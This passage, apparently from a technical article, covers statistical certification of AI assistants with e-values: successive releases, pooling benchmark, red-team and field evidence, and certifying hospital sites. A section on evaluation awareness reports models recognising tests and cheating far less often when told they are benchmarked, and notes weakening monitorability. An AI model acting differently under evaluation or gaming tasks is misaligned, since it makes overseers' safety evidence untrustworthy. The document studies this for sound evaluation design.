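$$\frac{\alpha_t E_t}{R+1} \;=\; \alpha\,\gamma_t\,E_t .$$

If release t is unsafe, E_t has an expected value of at most 1. Adding up the contributions gives an expected proportion of at most α. The e-values need not be independent, so the releases may share graders, traffic or outages.

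A false discovery rate of 5% allows some unsafe releases as long as most approved ones are safe. A company for which one unsafe release would be a disaster can leave out the factor R + 1, which keeps the threshold at 200 for all ten releases. The chance of ever approving an unsafe release is then at most 5%. This stricter rule has less power. In Guo's simulation of 500 candidates, of which 5% were real improvements, it adopted 41.5% of the improvements, while e-LOND adopted 61.9%. Two newer methods from *e-GAI* (2025), e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, adopted about 89%, but they require each e-value to be valid given the earlier history, which is a stronger condition than e-LOND's.

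Methods such as e-LOND cannot correct a test of the wrong claim. In Guo's two-environment simulation, adding e-LOND to the development-only procedure lowered its false discovery rate only from 62.4% to 62.1%.

### Releases chosen with the test data

All these methods require the developer to finish a release before anyone opens the data that will test it. Guo measured what happens otherwise, using candidates that looked good in development but were exactly on the boundary of the null in the audit environment, so every adoption would have been false. With 64 variants to choose from and a threshold of 20, Guo compared three procedures over 100,000 trials each:

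| Procedure | False crossings |
|---|---|
| Choose a variant on development data, freeze it, then test it | 0.052% |
| Test all 64, choose the best, and count the same evidence | 3.802% |
| Test all 64, choose the best, then test it again on new data | 0.063% |

The 3.8% is still below the 5% that a threshold of 20 permits, but only because the two-environment test is very conservative here. The rate rose almost in proportion to the number of variants, from 0.06% for one to 0.22% for four and 0.99% for sixteen. At that pace, it would pass 5% at about 100 variants. Guo gave each variant independent data. Variants tested on one shared log would probably produce more similar scores and a smaller increase.

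e-LOND's tolerance of dependence does not help with this problem. It allows the e-values of different releases to be related in any way, but each must still have an expected value of at most 1 if its release is unsafe. The highest of 64 scores doesn't meet that condition. Testing the chosen variant again on new data solves the problem because the first round then serves only to choose it.

Guo treats an assistant as a new candidate after any change to its weights, prompt or settings. If a failure at hospital C leads the developer to rewrite the assistant's instructions, the developer can use the log containing that failure to guide the repair and set the next stake. But the repaired assistant's certification score must restart at 1 and be built from new interactions.

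Developers who don't have new data for every candidate can raise the threshold instead. If developers audit four finished candidates on the same traffic and release the best, Usama and Qadir divide the error level by four, which raises a threshold of 20 to 80. Reusing that traffic for later releases requires a much larger increase, because each choice influences which models come next. By the third round there are 4³ = 64 possible sequences of choices, so the threshold has to rise 64-fold.

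New interactions are not enough if the update has changed how the grader behaves. For example, a model that writes more confidently may get better grades from an automated grader without being more accurate. Lonkar therefore requires evaluators to compare the everyday grader with a more trusted procedure, such as review by several people, on a separate sample for each finished candidate. Lonkar has tested this only in a simplified simulation. It also adds grading work to every release, which offsets some of the work saved by reusing old evidence.

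## How can benchmark tests, red-teaming and field data be pooled?

A new release has no field record at launch, but it usually comes with benchmark results and red-team reports. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), for example, covers fixed test sets, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and explains where each falls short. An evaluator can merge e-values from such sources into evidence for one safety claim only if each is an e-value against the same null. In the running example, the null is that the assistant now in use fails in at least 1% of real interactions. A benchmark result applies only to the benchmark's own questions, or at most to others drawn the same way.

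Red-team results are further from the null because testers pick cases that look likely to fail. Zhou and colleagues point out that such cases can't support conclusions about average performance. They audited a system that uses a language model to extract social information, such as housing problems or substance use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst of 28 categories. If the target is 83%, the system meets it on average but not in every sizeable group of inputs. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, so the error rate in its sample would overstate the system's average error rate.

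Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, divides a check of a forecasting system into four choices: the form of the data, the measure of error, the hypothesis and the testing procedure. Pooled sources may differ in data form and testing procedure, but they need the same hypothesis and must count the same things as failures. Valentin's two main examples differ in all four choices. One uses a p-value to check whether the uncertainty stated in a set of weather forecasts is exactly right. The other uses a running e-value to check whether a robot is overconfident about its position. Both are alarm tests, because the null is that the forecasts are sound. A certification test would need the null that the forecasts are overconfident by more than a stated tolerance.

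The evaluator may therefore have to convert a result from a p-value into an e-value, and then from a claim about the test into a claim about the field.

### Turning p-values into e-values

A calibrator is a function f that turns any p-value into an e-value. It must never be negative, must never increase as p increases, and must satisfy

$$\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp \;\le\; 1 .$$

If the null is true, a valid p-value is at most u with probability at most u. In the borderline case it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the integral is then the expected value of f(p). If the p-value tends to be larger than that, f(p) can only be smaller on average. A common family of calibrators uses a constant κ between 0 and 1:

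$$f(p)=\kappa p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad \int_0^1 \kappa p^{\kappa-1}\,dp \;=\; \Big[p^{\kappa}\Big]_0^1 \;=\; 1 .$$

With κ = 1/2 this is 1/(2√p), the formula used earlier to convert the SymPol p-value. It turns a p-value of 0.001 into an e-value of 15.8, which is below the threshold of 20, although most scientists would regard 0.001 as strong evidence. To reach 20, the p-value must be 0.000625 or less.

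Other calibrators give larger e-values for some p-values and smaller ones for others. Replacing the highest score e with 1/p also turns the adjusters from the section on stopping decisions into calibrators. For example, √e − 1 becomes 1/√p − 1.

| p-value | κ = 1/2 | κ = 0.1 | 1/√p − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 50.1 | 30.6 |

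The evaluator has to choose the calibrator before seeing the p-value. Someone who picks κ afterwards to maximize the result gets 53 from a p-value of 0.001, but that number is not an e-value.

When the raw data are available, computing an e-value from them is much better than converting a p-value. A run of 299 clean interactions has a p-value of just under 0.05 against a failure rate of 1%, which the κ = 1/2 calibrator turns into an e-value of 2.2. The same run gives an e-value of 20.2 if the evaluator had planned to score it with q = 0. Reaching 20 through the p-value would take 735 clean interactions.

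A calibrator also can't repair an invalid p-value. If the benchmark team kept adding questions until the result was significant, or published the best of several runs, the p-value will be too low and the resulting e-value too high. Calibration also leaves the null hypothesis unchanged, so an e-value converted from a benchmark p-value is still evidence about the benchmark.

### From the test rate to the field rate

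To connect the two settings, the evaluator needs an assumption about how much worse the assistant can be in the field. Suppose the field failure rate is at most B times the test failure rate:

$$p_{\text{field}} \;\le\; B\,p_{\text{test}} .$$

Suppose the field rate is at most B times the test rate. If the field rate is at least 1%, the test rate must then be at least 1%/B. An e-value against the null "the test rate is at least 1%/B" therefore has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the field rate is at least 1%, so it is also an e-value against the field null. The bound B has to come from outside the test, and the evaluator has to fix it before seeing the results.

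The table shows how many clean test cases are needed to reach a score of 20. The middle column uses q = 0, the most favorable stake when there are no failures. The last column uses q equal to one fifth of the limit, as in the running example.

| B | Limit for the test rate | Clean cases, q = 0 | Clean cases, q = one fifth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1 | 1% | 299 | 373 |
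| 5 | 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,871 |
| 15 | 0.067% | 4,493 | 5,615 |
| 25 | 0.04% | 7,488 | 9,360 |

The data needed grows roughly in proportion to B. Benchmark cases are often easy to obtain, so a B of 5 or even 25 may be practical.

Choosing too small a B is more dangerous. Suppose the evaluator assumes B = 5, but the assistant fails in 1% of real interactions and 0.05% of test cases, a ratio of 20. It then has a 47% chance of getting through 1,497 test cases without a failure and being approved, although the evaluator meant to limit the chance of approving an unsafe system to 5%. More test data would make this worse, because with q at one fifth of the limit, the score tends to grow at a test failure rate of 0.05% and will eventually pass 20.

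If attackers cause failures at least ten times as often as ordinary users do, B is 0.1 and red-teaming needs only 29 clean attempts, as the first row of the table shows. That assumption may be reasonable for jailbreaks, but attackers looking for jailbreaks may never trigger an ordinary mistake such as misreading a lab result. The bound also has to hold for each new attempt, given the earlier ones. If the testers run out of ideas and rephrase one failed attack 29 times, the score still reaches 20, even though the bound may no longer hold.

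An alarm test needs the opposite bound, a limit on how much *better* the assistant can do in the field than in testing. Without this limit, a 5% failure rate in red-teaming does not show that the assistant fails in more than 1% of real interactions, though it does show that the failure is possible, which may be reason enough to fix it.

### What could justify a value of B

Part of B comes from the mix of cases. Divide the inputs into kinds x, such as dosage questions or appointment requests. Suppose that no kind is more than B₁ times as common in the field as in the test, and that the assistant fails on each kind at most B₂ times as often in the field. Write f(x) and t(x) for the share of each kind in the field and in the test, and r_f(x) and r_t(x) for the failure rates. Then

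$$p_{\text{field}} \;=\; \sum_x f(x)\,r_f(x) \;\le\; \sum_x B_1t(x)\,B_2r_t(x) \;=\; B_1B_2\,p_{\text{test}} .$$

For example, if dosage questions are 20% of the benchmark and 60% of the field traffic, and no other kind of question is more underrepresented, then B₁ is 3. If the assistant might also fail up to five times as often in real use as on the benchmark for the same kind of question, B is 15. An evaluator who knows the field mix can avoid the factor of 3 by drawing test questions in the same proportions as the field traffic.

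If a kind of input occurs in the field but never in the benchmark, B₁ is infinite. If such inputs make up 2% of field traffic and the assistant always fails on them, the field failure rate is at least 2%, however well the assistant does on the benchmark. The evaluator has to test these inputs separately or leave them out of the claim.

B₂ is harder to justify. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) studies "projectibility", which is whether a conclusion about observed cases extends to particular unobserved ones. To find problems, it compares two studies on the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period, and any mismatch needs its own evidence. In the hospital example, all five could differ. The developer may have tested the bare model on short exam questions in the spring and marked the answers right or wrong. The hospital uses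 the model with its own instructions and patient records, in long conversations in the autumn, and counts a dangerous dose as a failure.

Reynolds gives a hypothetical legal example in which two good results don't show how good the final work is. A model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts. Lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that finds its own sources. But if the application leaves out a controlling precedent in 20% of requests, and nobody checks for omissions, 20% of the finished memos are defective. The benchmark did not cover the search for sources, so no value of B can be derived from it. Reynolds also cites companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved real documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for two of the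 tools.

Even when all five features match, a ratio that holds on average can be wrong for a particular system. In another of Reynolds's examples, reviewers catch 90% of draft errors across several systems. The systems with the best benchmark scores mostly make errors of omission, which reviewers tend to miss, so the 90% is too high for them. Similarly, a B estimated from older, weaker models could be too small for a stronger one.

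The evaluator could try to measure B by running the same assistant on tests and in the field. But B is a ratio, and estimating it requires failures in both settings. If neither has produced any, the data give no information about B. An evaluator with enough field data to estimate B precisely could probably test the field rate directly. Reynolds calls this "replacement", where local evidence supports the narrower claim without using the benchmark.

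### When the model recognizes the test

B₂ also depends on whether the model behaves differently when it seems to be under test. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the wider findings, and 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also gives the figure.

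The figure rules out arguing for a small B on the grounds that the model can't tell tests from real use. B could still be small, because a model can suspect a test and behave as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and argues that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior. Anthropic did report that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. This suggests that awareness affects behavior, but it doesn't show whether failures become rarer or more common, or by how much.

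Under two strong assumptions, the 96% figure gives a value for B. Let u be the failure rate in the 4% of tests where the model did not consider that it might be under evaluation. The overall test failure rate is at least 0.04u, even if the model never fails in the other 96%. If the field failure rate is no higher than u, it is at most 25 times the test failure rate. B = 25 would then be enough, and the evaluator would need 7,488 clean test cases. But the 4% may have been unusually easy cases, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The figure also comes from alignment tests, and questions about drug doses may look less like tests.

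Direct comparisons of behavior are more useful, but their results disagree. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar production situations. All six models did worse in the evaluations, which would put the average ratio below 1. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

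A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable models found the opposite for one of them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, a ratio of almost 5, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 behaves in the field as it did without the added line, B would have to be about 5 for this kind of task. The author calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial environment with cheating rates far above 1%. They still suggest that a B large enough for one version may be too small for the next.

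Field data can also need such a bound. Hospitals might use an automated monitor to find failures in their logs, and it will miss some. If it catches at least half of them, the true failure rate is at most twice the recorded one, so B is 2. The number of clean interactions needed then rises from 373 to 747. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch undesirable behavior are weakening, some faster than expected. An assumed detection rate therefore needs rechecking for each new model.

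### Which merging rule suits which sources

Once every source has an e-value against the field null, the choice of rule depends on how the data overlap.

| Sources | Rule |
|---|---|
| Two analyses of the same transcripts | Average, with weights fixed in advance |
| A test, then new field data on the same version | Product |
| Two benchmarks that share some questions | Count each shared question once, or average |
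| Sources whose dependence is unknown | Average, with weights fixed in advance |

Suppose a developer and an outside auditor each analyze the same 500 transcripts and get e-values of 15.8 and 8. The average is 11.9. The product is 126, but it counts every transcript twice, even if the two used different graders or statistical methods.

The hospital can multiply the test score by the score from new field data, even if it adopted the assistant because of its good test results. With B = 5 and q at one fifth of the limit, 1,000 clean test cases give a score of 4.96. The field score then has to reach only 4.03, which takes 174 clean interactions instead of 373. Each clean test case counts about a fifth as much as a clean field interaction. If B were 25, it would count about a twenty-fifth as much, and the same 1,000 cases would replace only 40 field interactions.

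As with successive releases, the test score does not carry over if the developer changes the assistant before the field count begins.

Partial overlap between benchmarks can change a decision. Suppose two benchmarks have 1,000 questions each, 300 of them in common, and the assistant answers all of them safely. With B = 5, multiplying the two scores gives 24.6, which passes the threshold, but counting each of the 1,700 different questions once gives 15.2, which does not. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but two benchmarks may also contain reworded versions of the same questions. Reynolds warns more generally that evidence can look stronger than it is when studies reuse the same items, scoring method or family of models. If the evaluator can't separate the overlapping part, averaging the two scores is the safe choice.

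An evaluator who averages e-values has to fix both the sources and their weights in advance. Suppose the field data has a weight of 0.6 and an e-value of 12, while a benchmark and a red-team exercise each have a weight of 0.2, with e-values of 30 and 2. The average is 13.6. Dropping the red-team exercise afterwards and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 would raise the average to 16.5, but this would not be valid evidence.

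A hospital that worries that a poor benchmark result will wipe out good field evidence can use the hedged product. If it decides in advance to stake only half of its score on the benchmark, it needs about 86 clean field interactions to make up for a benchmark score of zero. Hedging does not protect against a B that is too small, because half of the inflated benchmark score still counts.

### E-values in AI evaluation and safety cases

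The AI evaluation methods described so far mostly use e-values within one kind of evidence. E-values are especially new in audits that search for groups of inputs on which a system performs poorly. Zhou and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that theirs was the first e-value framework for highly targeted, adaptive audits of AI systems. In some of their experiments, an audit reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations, which suits the many developers who work with test sets of only 10 to 50 cases.

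A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A pooled e-value could supply the statistical part, but the bound B would need a separate argument. The safety case should therefore show how much the result depends on B. For the hospital with 1,000 clean test cases and 174 clean field interactions, the pooled score is 20.1 for a reader who accepts B = 5 and 5.6 for one who thinks B could be as high as 25. For a reader who doesn't accept any bound, only the field score of 4.1 counts.

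## How can one say which sites are safe without being misled by selection?

A large network will usually have at least one hospital with a high e-value, even if none of its systems is safe. Suppose every site is unsafe and each e-value is 20 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, which is the worst case that a valid e-value allows. With 20 independent sites, the chance that at least one shows a 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the company publishes only its best result, the test will appear to have a 5% error rate when the actual rate is 64%.

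The highest of K e-values can have an expected value of K when the sites are strongly dependent, as an earlier example showed. Independent sites can come close to that limit. If each of 20 independent sites has an e-value of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and 0 otherwise, the expected value of the highest is 19.8. Dividing the highest e-value by 20 corrects for selecting the best site, but that site then needs an e-value of 400 rather than 20, which takes 745 clean interactions instead of 373.

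### Dropped sites, restarts and rules chosen afterwards

Leaving poor sites out of a pool has a similar effect. Suppose ten independent hospitals all have unsafe systems, and each has an e-value of 3 with probability 1/4 and 1/3 with probability 3/4. The product reaches 20 only if at least seven hospitals have an e-value of 3, and the probability of that is 0.35%. If the company drops every hospital with an e-value below 1, three hospitals with an e-value of 3 are enough, and the probability rises to 47%.

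The company can prevent misleading selection by committing to the list of sites before it sees any results. If a hospital on the list never reports, the evaluator can count its e-value as zero, because lowering a valid e-value never makes it invalid. In an average of ten e-values, this loses at most a tenth of the total weight. A zero would reduce a plain product to zero, but it would only halve a hedged product that replaces each site's e-value E with (1 + E)/2.

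Resetting the score to 1 after a failure also hides bad results. A system that fails in exactly 1% of interactions has a 2.4% chance of getting through 373 interactions without a failure. If the evaluator starts again after every failure, the chance that at least one of the first 20 attempts succeeds is 38%, and the system is certain to pass eventually if the attempts continue without limit.

The evaluator can allow restarts safely by dividing a fixed budget among the attempts. For example, the first attempt might get half of the starting money, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, with unspent money held as cash. The total is a weighted average of the attempts' scores and the constant 1, with the weights fixed in advance, so it remains valid. The first attempt now has to reach 39 to bring the total to 20, which takes 456 clean interactions. If the evaluator abandons it at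 a score of 0.1, the second attempt needs 543 clean interactions to bring the total to 20. An evaluator who had put everything into one attempt and fallen to 0.1 would need 659 to reach 20.

This budget is only for repeated attempts on the same system, because a repaired assistant counts as a new release.

The third kind of selection is to calculate both the product and the average and report the larger. Like the maximum from SymPol, the larger result is not an e-value. With two of the ten hospitals in the example, its expected value is 1.375. Fixing a mixture in advance, such as half the average plus half the product, solves the problem. Vovk and Wang show that such mixtures are valid for both independent and sequentially valid e-values.

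### Choosing sites with e-BH

These repairs make a single pooled number valid, but the number doesn't tell anyone which hospitals are safe. To certify particular sites, the evaluator has to reject their individual nulls. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, propose a method for this called e-BH. Like e-LOND, the method for successive releases, it keeps the false discovery rate at or below α. Here that rate is the expected share of certified sites that are unsafe. e-BH has three steps:

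1. Sort the K e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Compare the kth largest with the threshold K/(αk).
3. Find the largest k for which the e-value meets its threshold, and certify the k sites with the highest e-values.

With five sites and an α of 5%, the threshold is 100/k.

| k | E-value | Threshold | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | yes |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | yes |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | yes |
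| 4 | 8 | 25 | no |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 | no |

e-BH certifies three sites. Bonferroni requires a score of 100 from every site and certifies only the first. A failed comparison early in the list does not end the procedure. If all five sites scored 22, the first four comparisons would fail and the fifth would succeed, so e-BH would certify all five.

The proof follows the one for e-LOND. If e-BH certifies R sites, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so an unsafe site on the list adds at most αE/K to the false share. With K₀ unsafe sites in the network,

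$$\text{false discovery rate} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha K_0}{K} \;\le\; \alpha .$$

Like e-LOND, e-BH works under any dependence between sites. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, its older counterpart for p-values, needs independence or a certain kind of positive dependence. To cover every kind of dependence, it must divide α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 4.5 for 50 sites.

Wang (2021), in *Multiple hypothesis testing with e-values and dependence*, simulated 500 streams tested one after another, where earlier results influenced when each test stopped. e-BH made 74.4 discoveries on average, and 1.6% of them were false, below the 3.75% its guarantee allowed. The corrected p-value method made 70.6 discoveries. The uncorrected one made 77.0, with 2.1% false, but has no guarantee in this setting. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH's false discovery rate is often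 far below its target, which reduces its power, and presents this as the main obstacle to wider use.

e-BH also tolerates small flaws in the e-values. Wang and Ramdas show that if unsafe sites' e-values have expected values of at most 1 + ε, the false discovery rate is at most α(1 + ε). Small flaws can compound over a long log, however. If graders miss half the failures at sites that fail in exactly 1% of interactions, the expected score after 373 interactions is about 4.5 instead of 1, and the bound rises from 5% to about 22%.

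### Selection that e-BH permits

An evaluator may want to narrow the list after seeing the scores, for instance to hospitals that are ready to expand. Wang and Ramdas allow any such screening if the evaluator then runs e-BH on the remaining sites S at the reduced level α|S|/K, where K is the original number of sites. The thresholds therefore still depend on K. If someone picks only the best of 50 sites, its e-value has to reach 1,000 at α = 0.05, instead of the 20 required for a single site chosen in advance.

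The evaluator may also collect more data only at the sites where results look promising. Ramdas and Wang show that the evaluator can multiply each selected site's e-value by a new one that is valid given the earlier data, and leave the other sites' e-values unchanged. In the example, the fourth site has a score of 8 and needs 25. Another 142 clean interactions would be enough to certify it.

The evaluator can even choose the error level after seeing the scores, for example by reporting the same three sites at a level of 4.2%, or only the first site at 1.25%. The guarantee is then that the false share divided by the reported level has an expected value of at most 1. Lists reported at 4.2% may still average more than 4.2% unsafe sites, because the evaluator may have chosen that level only when the scores were misleadingly high.

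### When one false certificate matters

A false discovery rate of 5% may not suit a safety claim. If the procedure always certified three sites, it could have a 15% chance of including one unsafe site and still meet the limit, because the expected share of unsafe sites would be a third of 15%, or 5%. If it always certified 100 sites, five of them could be unsafe on average.

One hospital's certificate can also depend on how well the others do. A site with a score of 22 fails if it is the only promising one of five, but passes if the other four all score 400. An improved version of e-BH takes this further. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, certify a set R of sites if, for every group A of sites,

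$$\text{average e-value in } A \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\text{number of sites in both } A \text{ and } R}{\text{number of sites in } R} .$$

If A is the group of unsafe sites, the fraction on the right is the false share, so the false share is at most α times the average e-value of the unsafe sites. That average has an expected value of at most 1. This closed e-BH procedure needs no extra assumptions and always certifies at least as many sites as e-BH.

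For scores of 60, 39 and 11, e-BH certifies two sites and closed e-BH certifies all three. (The paper says e-BH certifies only one, but 39 is above the second threshold of 30.) The third site's score of 11 would not be enough to certify it even if it were the only site tested. In the five-site example, both methods certify the same three sites, but closed e-BH would also certify the site with a score of 8 if the lowest score were 2 instead of 0.5.

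This trade may be reasonable when deciding which hospitals can move to lighter monitoring, if later checks are likely to catch mistakes. For certificates that patients rely on, it seems better to limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate.

### Closed testing

Bonferroni limits the chance of certifying at least one unsafe site, but closed testing does so with more power. To decide whether to certify a site, the evaluator considers every group of sites that contains it, including the site alone, and averages the e-values in each group. The smallest of these averages is the site's adjusted score, and the evaluator certifies the site if that score is at least 20.

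Suppose N is the set of all unsafe sites. Each unsafe site's adjusted score cannot exceed the average over N, because the site belongs to N. That average is a valid e-value, since every null in N is true. Certifying any unsafe site therefore requires the average to reach 20, which happens at most 5% of the time. The evaluator doesn't need to know which sites are in N, and the sites may depend on one another in any way.

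The evaluator can find the smallest average by adding the other sites one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring, without listing every group. For the site with a score of 40, the averages are 40 for the site alone, 20.25 with the lowest site added, 16.2 with the lowest two and 27.1 with the lowest three. The adjusted score is the smallest of these, 16.2, so the site narrowly fails. It would pass after another 32 clean interactions.

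If the sites' e-values are independent or sequentially valid, Vovk and Wang also allow multiplying them instead of averaging. A site's smallest product is its own e-value multiplied by all the other sites' e-values that are below 1.

| E-value | Smallest average | Smallest product |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 101.7 | 200 |
| 60 | 22.8 | 30 |
| 40 | 16.2 | 20 |
| 8 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averages certify two sites and products certify three. But if the lowest score were 0.1 instead of 0.5, products would certify only the first site, while averages would still certify two.

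When scores are combined by averaging, each additional site with a score near zero raises the score a given site needs to be declared safe by 20. In a network of 50, a site needs about 1,000 if the other 49 are near zero, the same as under Bonferroni, but only 20 if the others all score at least 20.

Closed testing also makes it safe to advertise the best result. The highest adjusted score among the unsafe sites has an expected value of at most 1, so the company may look at all the adjusted scores before choosing which to publicize. If one of 20 sites scores 20 and the rest score 0, the adjusted score of the top site is 1.

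### What pooling adds to separate tests

In *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, published in September 2026, Dubey and Huo look for a group score that works well regardless of how many nulls are false. They fix the set of hypotheses and the maximum number of observations in advance. Each stream follows one known distribution if its null is true and another if it is false. The streams must be independent given which nulls are false.

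For a group of m sites, their default score is

$$E_{\text{group}} \;=\; \prod_{k=1}^{m}(1+\gamma E_k)\;-\;1, \qquad \gamma = 2^{1/m}-1 .$$

Multiplying this out gives a weighted sum of the products over every possible subgroup, with weights that add up to 1. Subgroups containing a poor site add little to this sum, but the others still contribute. In closed testing on the five scores above, this rule certifies three sites, with an adjusted score of 20.2 for the third. If the lowest score were 0.1, the rule would certify two.

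The main result concerns the speed of rejecting a group's global null. Let D be the average growth in log score per observation from a stream whose null is false, and let l be the number of such streams in the group. As α becomes small, the number of rounds needed, with one observation per stream in each round, approaches

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{l\,D} .$$

To this level of approximation, no valid method can be faster. Averaging achieves this speed only when l is 1, and multiplying does so only when every null in the group is false. In the running example, a site that fails in 0.2% of interactions needs about 620 interactions at q = 0.2%. With ten such sites, the formula gives about 62 rounds, though the formula is only a rough guide at an α of 5%.

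Dubey and Huo simulated ten streams of normally distributed data, using a version of the score that weights each possible number of false nulls equally. The table shows the median number of rounds before each method rejected the global null.

| False nulls | Mixture of products | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 37 | usually never |
| 7 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

These gains apply only to the claim that at least one null is false. Pooling can't replace a hospital's own data when certifying that particular hospital. Dubey and Huo prove that if a method keeps the chance of any false rejection to at most α, it is no more likely to reject a given null by a given deadline than the best level-α test of that stream alone. This makes sense because, when the streams are independent, one hospital's log contains no information about whether another is safe.

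But pooling can reduce the penalty for testing many sites. In the simulations where every null was false, closed testing with products took an average of 25.1 rounds to reject each null with two streams and 29.5 with twelve. Bonferroni took 32.1 and 46.0.

Dubey and Huo also replayed comparisons of older language models on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark divided into ten groups of questions. The null for each group was that the larger model was no more accurate than the smaller one. For GPT-2 large against GPT-2 medium, their method rejected nine of the ten nulls, closed testing with averages rejected eight, and Bonferroni rejected four. Pooling helped much less when the effect was concentrated in one group. In data from an advertising experiment, where one of ten groups accounted for 74% of the net effect on website visits, their method, averages and Bonferroni all rejected that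 group's null at the same point, while products rejected none.

The independence assumption is the main obstacle to using this method for AI deployments. If hospitals share outages or jailbreaks, raising the threshold does not make the group score valid. The evaluator would have to go back to averages and could certify only two of the five hospitals above instead of three.
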